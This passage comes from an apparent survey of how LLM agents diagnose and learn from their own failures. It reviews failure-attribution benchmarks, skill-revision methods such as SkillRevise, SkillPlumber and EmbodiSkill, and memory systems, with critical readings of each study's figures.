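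Sometimes an agent fails without making a mistake. The survey *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) notes that a model reflecting on a single failure cannot tell random noise from a systematic error. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested what happens when the failure is pure chance. Each of 256 invented scenarios had a routine task and two tools, one with a recorded success rate of 80% to 93% and the other with 50% to 70%. In the key condition, an agent chose the better tool, which then failed because of a temporary error. A model wrote a lesson about this run using ReasoningBank's instructions. A new session of the same model, given the lesson and the full record of both tools, then chose a tool for the next run.

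Averaged over 11 models, the fresh session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. When an irrelevant note replaced the lesson, the rate was only 0.4%, although the session still had information about the recent failure. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39.1% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 27.7%, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. In one of its lessons, Opus 5.5 called a single failure "expected variance". When the worse tool happened to work, lessons about that success barely changed the next choice.

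Not all of the 11.6% is clear error, because in half of the scenarios an agent could reasonably suspect that the better tool had developed a fault. The effect was much smaller in the other half, where the record included a statement that failures were independent one-off events.

When Nakayashiki added a note to the instructions asking the model to judge the decision by what the agent had known at the time, the rate fell to 7.5%. It fell to 3.1% with a different, neutral set of instructions, which was the same for successes and failures and allowed the model to conclude that nothing needed to change. Neither change worked for Mistral Large 4, whose rate was 16.9% with the original instructions, 18.4% with the added note and 15.2% with the neutral instructions.

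Models can also invent a failure. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed five models the records of a simple board game and asked them to choose safeguards that would remove the failures. Every move in the records was legal and labeled as such. When the records contained a harmless pattern, a square that came up repeatedly, the models chose a safeguard against breaking a nonexistent rule in 15 of 60 runs, and they cited specific legal moves as violations. This never happened without the pattern. One model, GLM-5.1, accounted for 11 of the 15 cases, so the rate is weak evidence about models in general. The models stopped inventing violations when the researchers removed the assumption of failure from the instructions, and also when they told the models that the list of rules was complete.

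Both experiments used artificial tasks, and neither measured how often such situations arise in practice. But they suggest that a model asked to explain a failure tends to find an explanation, and that allowing it to conclude "nothing needs to change" can prevent some false lessons.

### A diagnosis that fits every failure

*SKILLREVISE* (2026) describes a method, SkillRevise, that makes diagnosis a separate step. A model writes a skill for a task, and the agent attempts the task with it. If the attempt fails, the method produces a diagnosis covering what the verifier requires, what failed and why, and what already works and should stay. A model then revises the skill, guided by a small set of general repair principles, and the agent tries again. The method allows up to three revisions and keeps the best version.

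The researchers tested SkillRevise on SkillsBench, a benchmark of varied professional tasks. Of 86 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 31 without a skill (36.05%), 35 with the initial skill and 53 with the skill that SkillRevise selected (61.63%). But SkillRevise diagnosed failures and tested repairs on these same 86 tasks, with up to four attempts at each. The gain therefore shows that the method can repair failures, but does not show whether the revised skills help with new tasks.

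Extra attempts do not seem to explain the whole gain. In a control, a model freely rewrote the skill after each failure, without a structured diagnosis, and the agent solved 33 tasks after three rounds. The comparison favors SkillRevise somewhat, because it uses SkillRevise's best version of each skill but only the control's last version.

The diagnosis's contribution is less clear. Without it, the score fell from 53 tasks to 28, below the 35 that the initial skills alone had solved. A method that keeps the best version should not end up below its starting point, so random variation between runs, or some other change in the procedure, may account for part of the drop. Another variant kept the rest of the method but told the model to revise the skill freely from the feedback, without using any labels for defects. It solved 52 tasks, so the labels seem to have added almost nothing.

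*SKILLREVISE* acknowledges that its diagnoses sometimes attribute a failure to the skill when the environment or the model caused it. The method is supposed to leave the skill alone when the evidence doesn't point to a defect in it, but it produced revisions for 50 of the 51 tasks on which the initial skill failed. When a model writes the diagnosis, the prompt also steers it toward the skill by having it explain why the skill helped, hurt or failed to help.

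The diagnoses did little to distinguish between causes. Across 208 entries, the label "context pollution" appeared 207 times; it apparently means that the skill gives the model distracting or unhelpful text. "False certainty" appeared 181 times, "over-specificity" and "wrong abstraction level" 54 times each, and "environment mismatch" once. The diagnosis required no separate model call in these runs, so fixed rules may have assigned the labels, which would help explain why they were so uniform.

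A label can help to identify a cause only if it appears more often with that cause than with others. "Context pollution" has almost no room to do so. In information theory, the most that a label $L$ can reveal about the cause $C$ is the label's own entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is. With $p = 207/208$,

$$I(L;C) \le H(L) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \approx 0.044 \text{ bits}.$$

A yes-or-no label that applied to half of the entries could carry up to one bit, more than 20 times as much as this one. "Context pollution" may well accurately describe nearly every skill that a model writes. But to show that it causes failures, one would have to find it less often in skills that work, and it seems to be common in those too. The 86 initial skills and 122 revisions add up to 208 versions, so there was probably one entry for each, including the 53 that passed. If so, at least 52 of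 those 53 had the label.

Two tasks in *SKILLREVISE* received diagnoses that included "context pollution" and "false certainty", but revising the skill fixed only one of them. In that task, a shopping site's checkout took 916 milliseconds when the limit was 800. The successful revision told the agent to measure the slow part, make a small fix and preserve everything that already passed. The verifier's report of the checkout time was more useful for this repair than either label. In the other task, the agent had to find filler words in a video, and its clips had the wrong total length. The diagnosis repeatedly gave the same two labels, and none of the revisions worked. The agent had solved this task without any skill, so the best repair was probably to remove the skill, which the method could not do.

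The method also produced more specific descriptions of what had failed. Of the 122 revisions, 45 mainly addressed a wrong method, such as an unsuitable solver, 18 a missed check and 11 a badly formatted output. Another 26 had no recorded type, and none mainly addressed a problem with the environment or tools. These categories describe the failure but don't identify its source. If an agent uses the wrong solver, rewriting the skill makes sense when the skill recommends that solver, but not when the model didn't follow a skill that recommends the right one.

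## How accurately models find the cause of a failure

A failed trajectory can run to dozens of steps, and a useful diagnosis has to identify the step that caused the failure. Researchers call this task failure attribution. They have built benchmarks of failed runs, each labeled with its faulty step, to measure how often a model finds that step.

### The decisive error

Most of these benchmarks ask for the decisive error, which is the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Let $R(\tau, t)$ be the run that would have followed if the agent had acted correctly at step $t$ of the failed trajectory $\tau$. With the verifier $V$ from before, the decisive step is

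$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \text{step } t \text{ is a mistake and } V(x, R(\tau,t)) = 1\,\}.$$

This is a counterfactual claim, because the log contains $\tau$ but not $R(\tau,t)$. In *Who Broke the System?*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) have a model read the log and estimate which correction would have saved the run. *AgenTracer*, which also trains models for this task, labels failures by replaying runs with changes. But as Xia and colleagues point out, changing one step also changes the prompts and tool results that later steps receive, which can make the conclusions unstable. The backbone's choices are also random, so replaying estimates a probability of success, and someone has to decide how high that probability must be for a correction to count as saving the run.

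The log of the ALFWorld statue task doesn't show where the lamp was, so a reader can't tell from it whether the agent would have succeeded by starting with the shelves.

Several steps can also qualify as the cause of a failure. *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of LLM agents. In that run, the team had to count the films that two rankings had in common. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. At step 16, another agent compared the rankings, but left out *Demon Slayer* and put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten. At step 19, the team reported five films instead of six.

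A correct comparison at step 16 would have fixed the answer, and so would a final check against the table at step 19. Under the definition, the cause is step 16, which is also the benchmark's label, because it is the earlier of the two. Step 12 doesn't count because the table was right. Only an agent that blamed step 16 would draw a lesson about reading the table. In future tasks, one that blamed step 12 might look for better sources, and one that blamed step 19 might double-check its final answers.

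Some failures have no decisive error in this sense. If an agent makes two mistakes that would each cause the task to fail on its own, correcting only one of them does not prevent the failure.

### How often models find the right step

When Who&When came out in 2025, the best method tested on it identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in only 14.2%. Newer models do much better but still miss the step about half the time or more.

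The benchmark contains 126 runs by automatically generated agent teams, averaging 9 steps, and 58 runs by hand-built teams, averaging 29. A random guess at the step that caused the failure would be right about 11% of the time in the first group and 3% in the second, or somewhat more often because lengths vary and short runs are easier to guess. Guessing the agent is easier because a run has fewer agents than steps.

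A larger successor, *Who&When Pro*, contains 12,326 failed trajectories. Its builders replay a successful run up to some point, inject an error there and let the run continue, so they know where the failure began. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested several recent models on the original benchmark by simply asking them for the faulty step. Deng and colleagues used both benchmarks to compare simple prompts with their own method, DeFA. These are some of the results, in percent:

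| Test set | Model and method | Right agent | Right step | Random guess at step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatic teams | GPT-5.6 Terra, simple prompt | 65.1 | 52.4 | about 11 |
| Who&When, automatic teams | Opus 5, simple prompt | 66.7 | 50.8 | about 11 |
| Who&When, hand-built teams | GPT-5.6 Terra, simple prompt | 67.9 | 35.7 | about 3 |
| Who&When, hand-built teams | Opus 5, simple prompt | 82.1 | 35.7 | about 3 |
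| Who&When, both parts | GLM-5.2, simple prompt | 62.5 | 17.9 | about 9 |
| Who&When, both parts | GLM-5.2, DeFA | 72.3 | 52.7 | about 9 |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | GLM-5.2, simple prompt | 67.4 | 69.7 | misleading (see below) |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | GLM-5.2, DeFA | 85.4 | 80.3 | misleading (see below) |

The agent scores in the last two rows cover only 89 runs, which is why one of them is lower than the step score beside it.

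Small differences between models mean little here, because Zheng and colleagues' percentages for the hand-built teams are consistent with a test set of only 28 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 25.0% and GPT-5.6 Terra 35.7%, probably a difference of three runs (7 and 10).

Exact scores can also understate how well a model locates a failure. With the simple prompt, GLM-5.2 named the exact step in 17.9% of runs but came within one step in 46.7%, and a lesson about the neighboring step may be nearly as useful. With DeFA the two figures were 52.7% and 57.1%, so much of its advantage was in picking the exact step.

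DeFA first works out which steps used the results of earlier steps. It then flags suspicious events and traces where each came from and what it affected. Finally, a model chooses the decisive one. This helps because the step that looks worst is often not the one that caused the failure. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this problem downstream contamination. In one of their examples, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and lands on an irrelevant page. Its later failed attempts to recover look more like errors than the click does.

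One method treats signs of trouble in later steps as evidence against the earlier steps they drew on. On the Who&When benchmark, with the small model Qwen3.5-9B, it found the right step in 47.6% of the runs by automatically built teams and 34.5% of those by hand-built teams, compared with 39.7% and 21.8% for the best prompting method with the same model. On another benchmark, TraceElephant, it found the right step in only 35.7% and 23.2% of runs in the two parts, so its performance on Who&When doesn't carry over to every benchmark.

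Models may also represent more about a failure than their written answers show. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of small open models. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the classifier found the step that caused the failure in 47.6% of runs by automatic teams, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt on the same model. Only the classifiers learned from labeled examples, so part of the gap may come from learning where this benchmark's errors tend to occur.

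### Are the labels right?

All of these scores assume that each failure has one correct label. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how far people agree by having three experts go through 289 logs and mark every step they thought contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. Some of the disagreement comes from different ideas about how to do the task. For example, one expert may expect an agent to search the web first, while another accepts starting from code.

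The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so some of the disagreement may be about minor errors rather than the main cause. But the disagreement suggests that a model can miss the official label and still have a reasonable diagnosis. In and colleagues go further and attribute the poor scores to the single-label benchmarks. They had models rank the suspicious steps and compared each ranking with the experts' combined ranking, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 for hand-built teams and 0.79 for automatically built ones, against 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. So the models tend to flag the steps that experts flag, but an agent that has to write one lesson still needs to choose among them.

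Injecting the error, as *Who&When Pro* does, removes the dispute about where the failure began, but it can also leave traces that reveal where the error is. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (October 2026), Xu and Gao tested whether the labels of three benchmarks could be predicted without properly examining the runs. On *Who&When Pro*, one of the three, they trained a simple word-based classifier that judged the agent's reasoning at each step separately and picked the most suspicious step. It found the injected error in all 311 runs of a text-game agent and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of a second agent system. GPT-4.1, which read whole trajectories, found it in 58.8% of the text-game runs.

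In one of these runs, the agent says a book is ready to be placed, although an earlier step had recorded that the book was not there. Recognizing the mistake should require checking the earlier step, but the classifier found it without doing so. Xu and Gao could not tell whether the agent's sentence sounded wrong or the injection had left a recognizable style.

In 310 of the 311 text-game runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the injected error, which also revealed where the error was. Small models that Xu and Gao trained on the labels scored between 99.7% and 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost at most 9 points, so they mostly did not rely on this cue.

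For the second agent system, always naming the last step as the cause of a failure would be right 52.1% of the time. A random guess is therefore a misleading baseline for *Who&When Pro*, and a score of 70% or 80% there is less impressive than it looks. The audit did not cover the original Who&When, where the failures arose naturally.

Natural failures seem to be a better test than injected ones. On AFTraj, another benchmark in the audit, GPT-4.1 and a word-based classifier that saw one turn at a time each found the faulty turn in 82 of 163 runs. The classifier did better than GPT-4.1 on injected errors (65.7% against 48.1%) but far worse on natural failures (20.0% against 54.5%). The type of task may explain some of this difference, because the coding tasks contained only injected errors. Training on artificial failures can still help. The *AgenTracer* model learned from replayed and injected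 failures, and it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet by up to 18.18% on the natural failures in Who&When.

### From the right step to the right explanation

An agent also has to know what was wrong with the step. Huang and colleagues test this separately in BenchTrace, using 1,821 recorded attempts at six kinds of task, including ALFWorld. Two models drafted annotations, and a human expert settled their disagreements about the main failures. The model being tested has to say whether an attempt contained a failure worth addressing, which steps it occurred in, and what the mistake was.

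Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 answered the first question correctly about 95% of the time, which is not hard when most attempts contain obvious failures. The other two questions were harder. When the models were given the correct steps and had to choose the type of mistake from a list, Qwen3-32B was right 45% of the time and GPT-4.1 56%. Fewer than 30% of either model's reflections were right on all three questions. Both models are well behind current models, so these figures probably understate what a new model can do.

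BenchTrace also measures whether a good reflection helps an agent avoid the same type of mistake later. Agents avoided repeating single-step mistakes 48.5% of the time when the backbone model's reflection was fully correct, compared with 37.3% otherwise.

Finding the right steps was not enough. When the backbone located the failure correctly, agents avoided the mistake 34.6% of the time, which was *less* than the 39.6% for the remaining cases. The 745 cases with the right location include the 363 fully correct ones. That leaves 382 with the right location and a wrong explanation, and their rate works out as

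$$\frac{745 \times 0.346 - 363 \times 0.485}{382} \approx 0.21.$$

When an agent's backbone found where the failure happened but gave the wrong reason for it, the agent avoided the mistake only about one time in five. A confident lesson about the wrong problem could cause this. But the mix of tasks differed between groups, so these cases may also come from tasks where the mistake was harder to avoid.

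There is stronger evidence that better diagnosis improves later performance. Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's diagnoses into Trace2Skill, the method that merges patches from many trajectories into one skill. Test accuracy was 6 to 15 points higher than with ordinary Trace2Skill. In the failure-only study, by contrast, removing the wrong lessons rarely improved held-out scores. Better diagnoses may help more when the method combines them with evidence from many other attempts.

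### Failures outside the agent

Sometimes a run fails even though the agent made no mistake. The instructions may be ambiguous, a service may be down, or the verifier may reject a correct answer.

Hu (2026), in *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, tested agents that learn from a stream of tasks, with one attempt at each. The agents used Agentic Context Engineering, a method that keeps a growing playbook of advice. On Toolathlon, a hard and varied benchmark of tool use, they did not consistently beat agents that learned nothing. To find out why, Hu built an automated procedure that checked 74 frequently failed tasks against the benchmark's internal files and the agents' trajectories. It found benchmark-related issues in all 74 tasks, and in 35 of them it also found evidence of a problem with the agent.

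Faulty tasks are probably overrepresented in Hu's sample, because Hu chose tasks that agents often failed, and a faulty task is likely to be one of those. The sample therefore doesn't show that most Toolathlon tasks are faulty. Suppose 10 tasks in a benchmark of 100 are faulty, and agents often fail 9 of them and 18 of the 90 sound ones. A third of the often-failed tasks would then be faulty, compared with a tenth of the whole benchmark. Hu explicitly declines to estimate an overall defect rate for this reason.

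The finding of 74 out of 74 also depends on the accuracy of the automated auditor. *Verifying the Verifiers* uses a software engineering benchmark to test how well models distinguish an agent's failures from defects in the task. Human annotators agreed with one another almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.929 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1). The best automated judge, which could run code and tests, reached 0.833. Weaker judges tended to attribute the agent's mistakes to defects in the task. Some of Hu's 74 could therefore be false alarms, and even a real issue with a task may not have caused the agent's failure. Even so, an agent that treats every failed score as its own mistake will sometimes learn to work around a broken test.

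### Learning from the point where a run goes wrong

One remedy is to find a point from which the run could still have succeeded, then show that it could. Feng, Wang and Sun (2026) do this in *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* with a method called SkillPivot. They observe that a failed attempt often begins well. An agent may find useful evidence before it starts repeating itself or misreading results, and a lesson about the whole attempt can discourage the useful steps as well as the mistakes.

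SkillPivot gives every step $t$ of the failed trajectory a score:

$$\hat V_t = 0.4\,\mathrm{Exec}_t + 0.3\,\mathrm{Prog}_t + 0.3\,\mathrm{Div}_t$$

$\mathrm{Exec}_t$ is high if the tool call worked and returned something usable. $\mathrm{Prog}_t$ measures how much closer the new observation is to the correct answer than any earlier observation was. $\mathrm{Div}_t$ is high if the action differs from previous ones. The method treats the lowest-scoring step as the turning point only if the scores stay low afterwards.

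A stronger model, the teacher, then takes over from that point with the same history. If it completes the task, another model compares the two endings and proposes a small change to the skill. Because both attempts share the same earlier steps, the comparison leaves out whatever the agent had already done well.

The teacher's success depended on where it took over. On ToolQA, a set of questions that agents answer with tools, it succeeded 56.2% of the time from SkillPivot's turning point, compared with 38.1% from a random point and 35.7% when it restarted the task. Feng and colleagues also had a model read the whole trajectory and name the turning point. Three judge models rated these points reasonable about as often as SkillPivot's (70.6% against 70.8%), but the teacher succeeded from them only 45.3% of the time. A diagnosis that judges rate as reasonable is evidently not always the most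 useful one for repairing the run.

The teacher's success does not prove that the agent's mistake at the turning point was decisive, because the teacher was a much larger model and received hints along the way. When the original Qwen3-32B acted as its own teacher, the success rate fell to 37.4%. The score also uses the correct answer, which an agent in a new environment wouldn't have.

Success on ToolQA rose from 53.2% with the original skills to 59.4% after SkillPivot had learned from six groups of tasks in turn, but that final score includes the tasks it learned from. A stricter test scored SkillPivot on each group just before it learned from that group. For the second to sixth groups, the gains over the original skills were 1.1, 2.9, 4.3, 1.0 and 0.2 points, an average of 1.9. So the skills transferred to new tasks, but the average gain was much smaller than the 6.2-point rise in the final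 score.

When Feng and colleagues replaced the paired endings with reflection on the entire failed trajectory, the revised skills did worse than the originals. Reflecting on the failure alone and imitating the teacher alone each helped a little. The full comparison worked best and produced the shortest edits.

### Checking a diagnosis against the next run

Another remedy is to treat the diagnosis as a hypothesis and test it. *Evolve Where It Matters* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillPlumber, which first checks how the agent used each instruction in its skill. A judge model labels every instruction as followed, not followed or, if the situation it is for never arose, not covered. The judge isn't shown whether the attempt succeeded. Tan and colleagues borrow the idea from software testing, where programmers look at which lines of code a failed test ran.

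In one example, a skill tells an agent to add up some orders and give the total in US dollars. All of the orders are in euros, so the agent decides that no conversion is necessary and fails. It follows the instructions to read the currency and round the total, and the instruction about refunds does not apply because there are none. It does not follow the instruction to give the total in dollars. Its reasoning shows why, so the revised skill tells it to convert the total even when all orders share a currency.

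With each revision, the diagnosing model records its explanation of the failure and a prediction of how the edit will change the next run. A fresh agent then attempts the task with the revised skill. If the agent follows the new instruction and still fails, the explanation was probably wrong or incomplete, and the model can withdraw the edit. The model can also stop if it finds no worthwhile edit.

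Tan and colleagues tested this on 207 tasks from three benchmarks, with up to five revisions per task. GPT-5.5 solved 90 tasks with its initial skills, 124 with SkillRevise and 143 with SkillPlumber. Across three models, SkillPlumber solved 64.7% to 70.5% of the tasks.

Since every method stopped at the first success, some of these successes were luck. To find out how many, Tan and colleagues reran the final skills three times on the 52 SkillsBench tasks that GPT-5.5 had failed with its initial skills. With the initial skills, GPT-5.5 now passed 7.0 of these tasks on average. SkillPlumber had repaired 24 tasks, and its skills passed 22.0 on average in the reruns. SkillRevise had repaired 17, but its skills passed only 7.3, hardly more than the initial skills. This casts doubt on how much of SkillRevise's original gain was lasting, although Tan and colleagues used a newer version of the benchmark.

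Without the coverage labels, the method repaired 19 of the 52 tasks instead of 24. The gap persisted in the reruns, which averaged 17.0 repairs instead of 22.0, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 9.7 for the difference. Both versions kept the recorded predictions, so the experiment doesn't show how much those contributed. SkillPlumber tested each skill on the same task it had used to revise that skill, so all of these gains are repairs of source tasks.

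The labels did change what the model revised. In the first round, it edited 51.9% of the instruction lines that the agent had not followed, compared with 25.0% without labels. It edited the lines that the agent had followed at about the same rate either way.

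## Household and robot tasks: a faulty skill or a skill not followed

When the agent in the order-total example left the sum in euros, its written reasoning showed which instruction it had ignored and why. Failures in household and robot tasks are usually harder to diagnose. A robot that fails to put an apple in a fridge may have mistaken something else for the apple, gone to the wrong place, not opened the fridge first, taken the steps in the wrong order or dropped the apple on the way. The verifier returns 0 in every case, but only some of these failures justify changing the agent's skill.

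### One verdict, many causes

Language models make many errors in planning household tasks even when they don't have to interpret images or handle objects. In *Embodied Agent Interface*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested 18 models in two household simulators, giving them the starting state of the scene in symbolic form. Plans that would not run in the simulator were common (45.2%), with missing steps at 19.5% (typically, not opening a box before taking something out of it) and unnecessary steps at 14.2% (typically, opening a box twice). These models are old, and their error rates differed a lot. On the longer tasks, GPT-4o left out a necessary step in 36% of its plans and o1-preview in 6%.

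A robot can also fail while carrying out a good plan. *Innata-0* (2026), a report on a robot system from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, points out that a gripper command can finish without the gripper grasping anything. A log that records only completed commands would not show this failure.

More detailed feedback helps separate these causes. In *LoTa-Bench* (2024), a failed attempt to pick up an object could produce a message that the object was not visible because it was in a particular container. Unlike a bare failure signal, that message identifies the missing step. But the experiment assumed that the agent knew where every object was, which a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would not know.

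A model can also respond badly to an accurate error message. Li and colleagues let models replan up to three times after such messages and found that the models could over-correct. For example, a planner that had forgotten to open one cabinet might start opening cabinets that were already open. This wastes a few steps in a single plan, but an agent that saves the over-correction as a rule will repeat it in later tasks.

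Suppose a skill contains the correct instruction "open the container before placing the object", and the agent has to put an apple in the fridge. The agent tries to put the apple in without opening the fridge, and repeats this until it runs out of steps. A model then reviews the attempt and attributes the failure to the instruction, although the agent never followed it. The model replaces the instruction with "if a container does not accept an object, leave the object on the nearest counter". In the next task, the agent has to put a mug in a closed cabinet. It follows the new instruction, leaves the mug on the counter and fails again.

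The first failure was an execution lapse, because the skill was correct but the agent did not follow it. The second failure came from a skill defect, meaning wrong, missing or vague content in the skill. The reviewing model created that defect by misdiagnosing the lapse.

To diagnose an execution lapse, a model has to establish both that the agent ignored an instruction and that the instruction was right. The trajectory can show the first. But the agent never opened the fridge, so the trajectory contains no evidence that opening it would have worked, and the model has to rely on other attempts or on general knowledge about fridges. The trajectory also may not show why the agent ignored the instruction. An agent working from images may have mistaken the closed fridge for an open one, in which case a reminder to open containers would not help much.

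### Four kinds of reflection

Ju and colleagues designed EmbodiSkill to tell lapses from defects before anything in the skill changes. The method divides a skill into a body, which contains the instructions, and an appendix, which contains reminders to follow particular instructions in the body. One model, the executor, attempts the tasks. Another, the reviser, reads each trajectory alongside the current skill and writes one of four kinds of reflection:

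| Outcome | Kind of reflection | What the reviser concludes | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Discovery | The attempt shows something useful that the skill lacks | Adds an instruction to the body |
| Success | Optimization | An instruction is valid, but there is a better way to carry it out | Improves that instruction in the body |
| Failure | Skill defect | An instruction is wrong, incomplete or too vague | Corrects that instruction in the body |
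| Failure | Execution lapse | An instruction is valid, but the executor did not follow it | Adds a reminder to the appendix |

Each reflection includes evidence from the trajectory and a proposed change, and all except discoveries must identify the instruction they are about. The reviser can write nothing if the trajectory offers no reliable evidence. When enough reflections have accumulated, it merges duplicates, resolves conflicts between the proposed changes to the body, and drops any it cannot reconcile. It then edits the affected instructions without changing the substance of the others. Finally, it updates the appendix to match the new body, including by deleting reminders about instructions that no longer exist. In the experiments, this cycle ran ten times, and the executor's weights stayed fixed throughout.

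In the fridge example, the reviser should compare the trajectory with the instruction about containers, see that the agent never opened the fridge, and add a reminder. The correct instruction would stay in the body.

The scheme has no label for a failure caused by bad perception, a slipping gripper or a broken task, so the reviser has to write nothing or choose a label that doesn't fit. The experiments also allowed only one reflection per trajectory, so an attempt with both a lapse and a defect could yield a lesson about only one of them. Finally, the reviser needs to know whether the attempt succeeded, which the agents in the failure-only study were never told.

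### How much the distinction helped

Ju and colleagues tested the method in ALFWorld, developing the skill on training tasks and then keeping it fixed for 134 held-out tasks. They compared it with an agent that had no skill, one with the initial skill, and one whose skill the reviser updated without distinguishing between kinds of reflection. The paper gives its main gains as relative percentages. Differences in points are easier to compare, so the last column gives EmbodiSkill's advantage over undifferentiated revision in points, with the number of tasks in brackets.

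| Executor | Reviser | No skill | Fixed skill | Undifferentiated revision | EmbodiSkill | Advantage in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.2 | 61.19 | 73.13 | 78.36 | 93.28 | 14.92 (20) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Gemini 3 Flash | 61.19 | 79.85 | 85.82 | 87.31 | 1.49 (2) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-5.2 | 46.27 | 65.67 | 70.90 | 86.57 | 15.67 (21) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Gemini 3 Flash | 46.27 | 58.95 | 67.91 | 85.82 | 17.91 (24) |

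In the first row, having a skill added 11.94 points, undifferentiated revision added 5.23, and the full method added another 14.92. The paper's "19.04%" is this last gain as a percentage of the previous score of 78.36. With its final skill, Qwen3.5-27B also did much better than GPT-5.2 attempting the tasks itself without a skill (70.89%).

These are large gains on held-out tasks, but undifferentiated revision beat the fixed skill in all four rows, by 5 to 9 points, so the gains don't show that it ruins skills. If the reviser did treat lapses as defects and overwrite good instructions, its useful changes outweighed the harm.

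The second row is also hard to explain. With Gemini 3 Flash as reviser and Qwen3.5-27B as executor, EmbodiSkill led by two tasks, which could easily be luck. It led by 24 tasks with the same reviser and the weaker executor, and by 20 with the same executor and the other reviser. The table has only one score for each combination, and two runs of the same method can produce different skills, so some of this variation may be due to chance.

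The comparison also changes several things at once. Undifferentiated revision does not identify the instruction at fault or sort reflections by type, and it has no separate appendix. Testing a reviser that made the same targeted edits but treated every failure as a defect in the skill would show how much it helps to distinguish faulty skills from skills not followed, but Ju and colleagues do not report that test.

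They also do not report how often the labels were right, which could be estimated by having people check a sample of lapses and defects. The labels may be unreliable, since the diagnoses in the failure-only study were often wrong. But the method could work fairly well even with unreliable labels. Labeling a failure as a lapse stops the reviser from editing the body, which protects a good instruction even if the agent failed for some other reason. Part of the gain may therefore come from making fewer and smaller edits.

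It is also unclear which version of the skill produced the 93.28%. Ju and colleagues measured the test score after each of the ten revisions, and they describe 93.28% as a level the agent reached during the process, after which its score stayed high. If this was the best of the ten scores rather than the last, picking it by its test score would make the method look slightly better than it is.

The ablation covers only ALFWorld's text game, where the agent reads the names of the objects in front of it. EmbodiSkill also raised scores on EmbodiedBench, where perception is a much bigger source of failure. With Qwen3-VL-32B as executor and Gemini 3 Flash as reviser, success rose from 34.67% to 52.33% on household rearrangement and from 46.33% to 61.33% on navigation. But these tests did not include a version that revises the skill without separating lapses from defects, so they don't show whether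 the distinction helps where the two are hardest to tell apart.

Running the task again with one source of error removed gives better evidence about the cause. *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (2026) describes a robot system that does this in simulation. One agent works from the observations the real robot would have. A second agent has the same model, skill library and starting state, but also receives the true names, positions, sizes and velocities of the objects. If only the second agent succeeds, the skills can evidently do the job, and the problem probably lies in what the first agent perceived. If both fail, the skills become suspect, but this doesn't prove they are defective, because both agents use the same model and could make the same planning mistake.

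### Memories that lowered the score

Ju and colleagues also tested three general-purpose memory systems, Mem0, LangMem and G-Memory, which store information from past attempts and retrieve it for later tasks. With Qwen3.5-27B as the executor, all three scored at least slightly higher on ALFWorld than the agent without memory. With the weaker Qwen2.5-14B, G-Memory raised the score from 46.27% to 67.16%, but LangMem lowered it to 36.57% and Mem0 to 12.69%.

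Mem0's result corresponds to 17 solved tasks, 16 of which involved examining an object under a lamp. The agent with Mem0 solved 16 of the 18 lamp tasks, compared with 13 for the agent without memory, but only one of the other 116 tasks. The retrieved memories may have pushed the agent toward a procedure that suited one type of task. The failures on the other tasks could also have a technical cause, such as a small model losing track of the required action format when its context fills with retrieved text, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

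EmbodiedBench shows a milder version of the same pattern. With the small executor Qwen3-VL-8B, Mem0 and LangMem lowered the household rearrangement score from 24.00% to 20.33% and 19.67%, and G-Memory lowered the navigation score from 45.00% to 37.33%. With the larger Qwen3-VL-32B, every memory system raised the score in both environments. Stored experience lowered the overall score only for the smaller executors, perhaps because they are worse at ignoring memories that do not apply.

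### Judging an early action by its later effects

Sometimes the agent makes the decisive mistake long before anything visibly goes wrong. *Learning from Trials and Errors* (Hong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that puts an object in an accessible compartment and blocks the only space for a larger object. The placement succeeds, so a reflection written immediately afterwards would probably be favorable. The statue task was similar, since leaving the statue on its shelf caused no problem at first.

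Reflective Test-Time Planning has the agent reassess its earlier actions. It also changes the agent's weights during the task instead of editing a skill. It uses three copies of one model: an action model that proposes actions, a scoring model that rates them in advance, and an evaluator that comments on them afterwards.

At each step, the action model proposes several actions, the scoring model rates each from 0 to 100, and the agent carries out the best one. The evaluator then describes what happened and why. When the agent reaches a milestone, such as leaving a room or failing repeatedly, or when its buffer of recent steps is full, the evaluator scores the earlier actions again in light of everything that has happened since. The new score $s$ becomes a reward $r$ between −1 and 1, which determines the training loss for the action $a$ in its context $x$:

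$$r = \frac{2s}{100} - 1, \qquad \ell = -r\,\log p_\theta(a \mid x)$$

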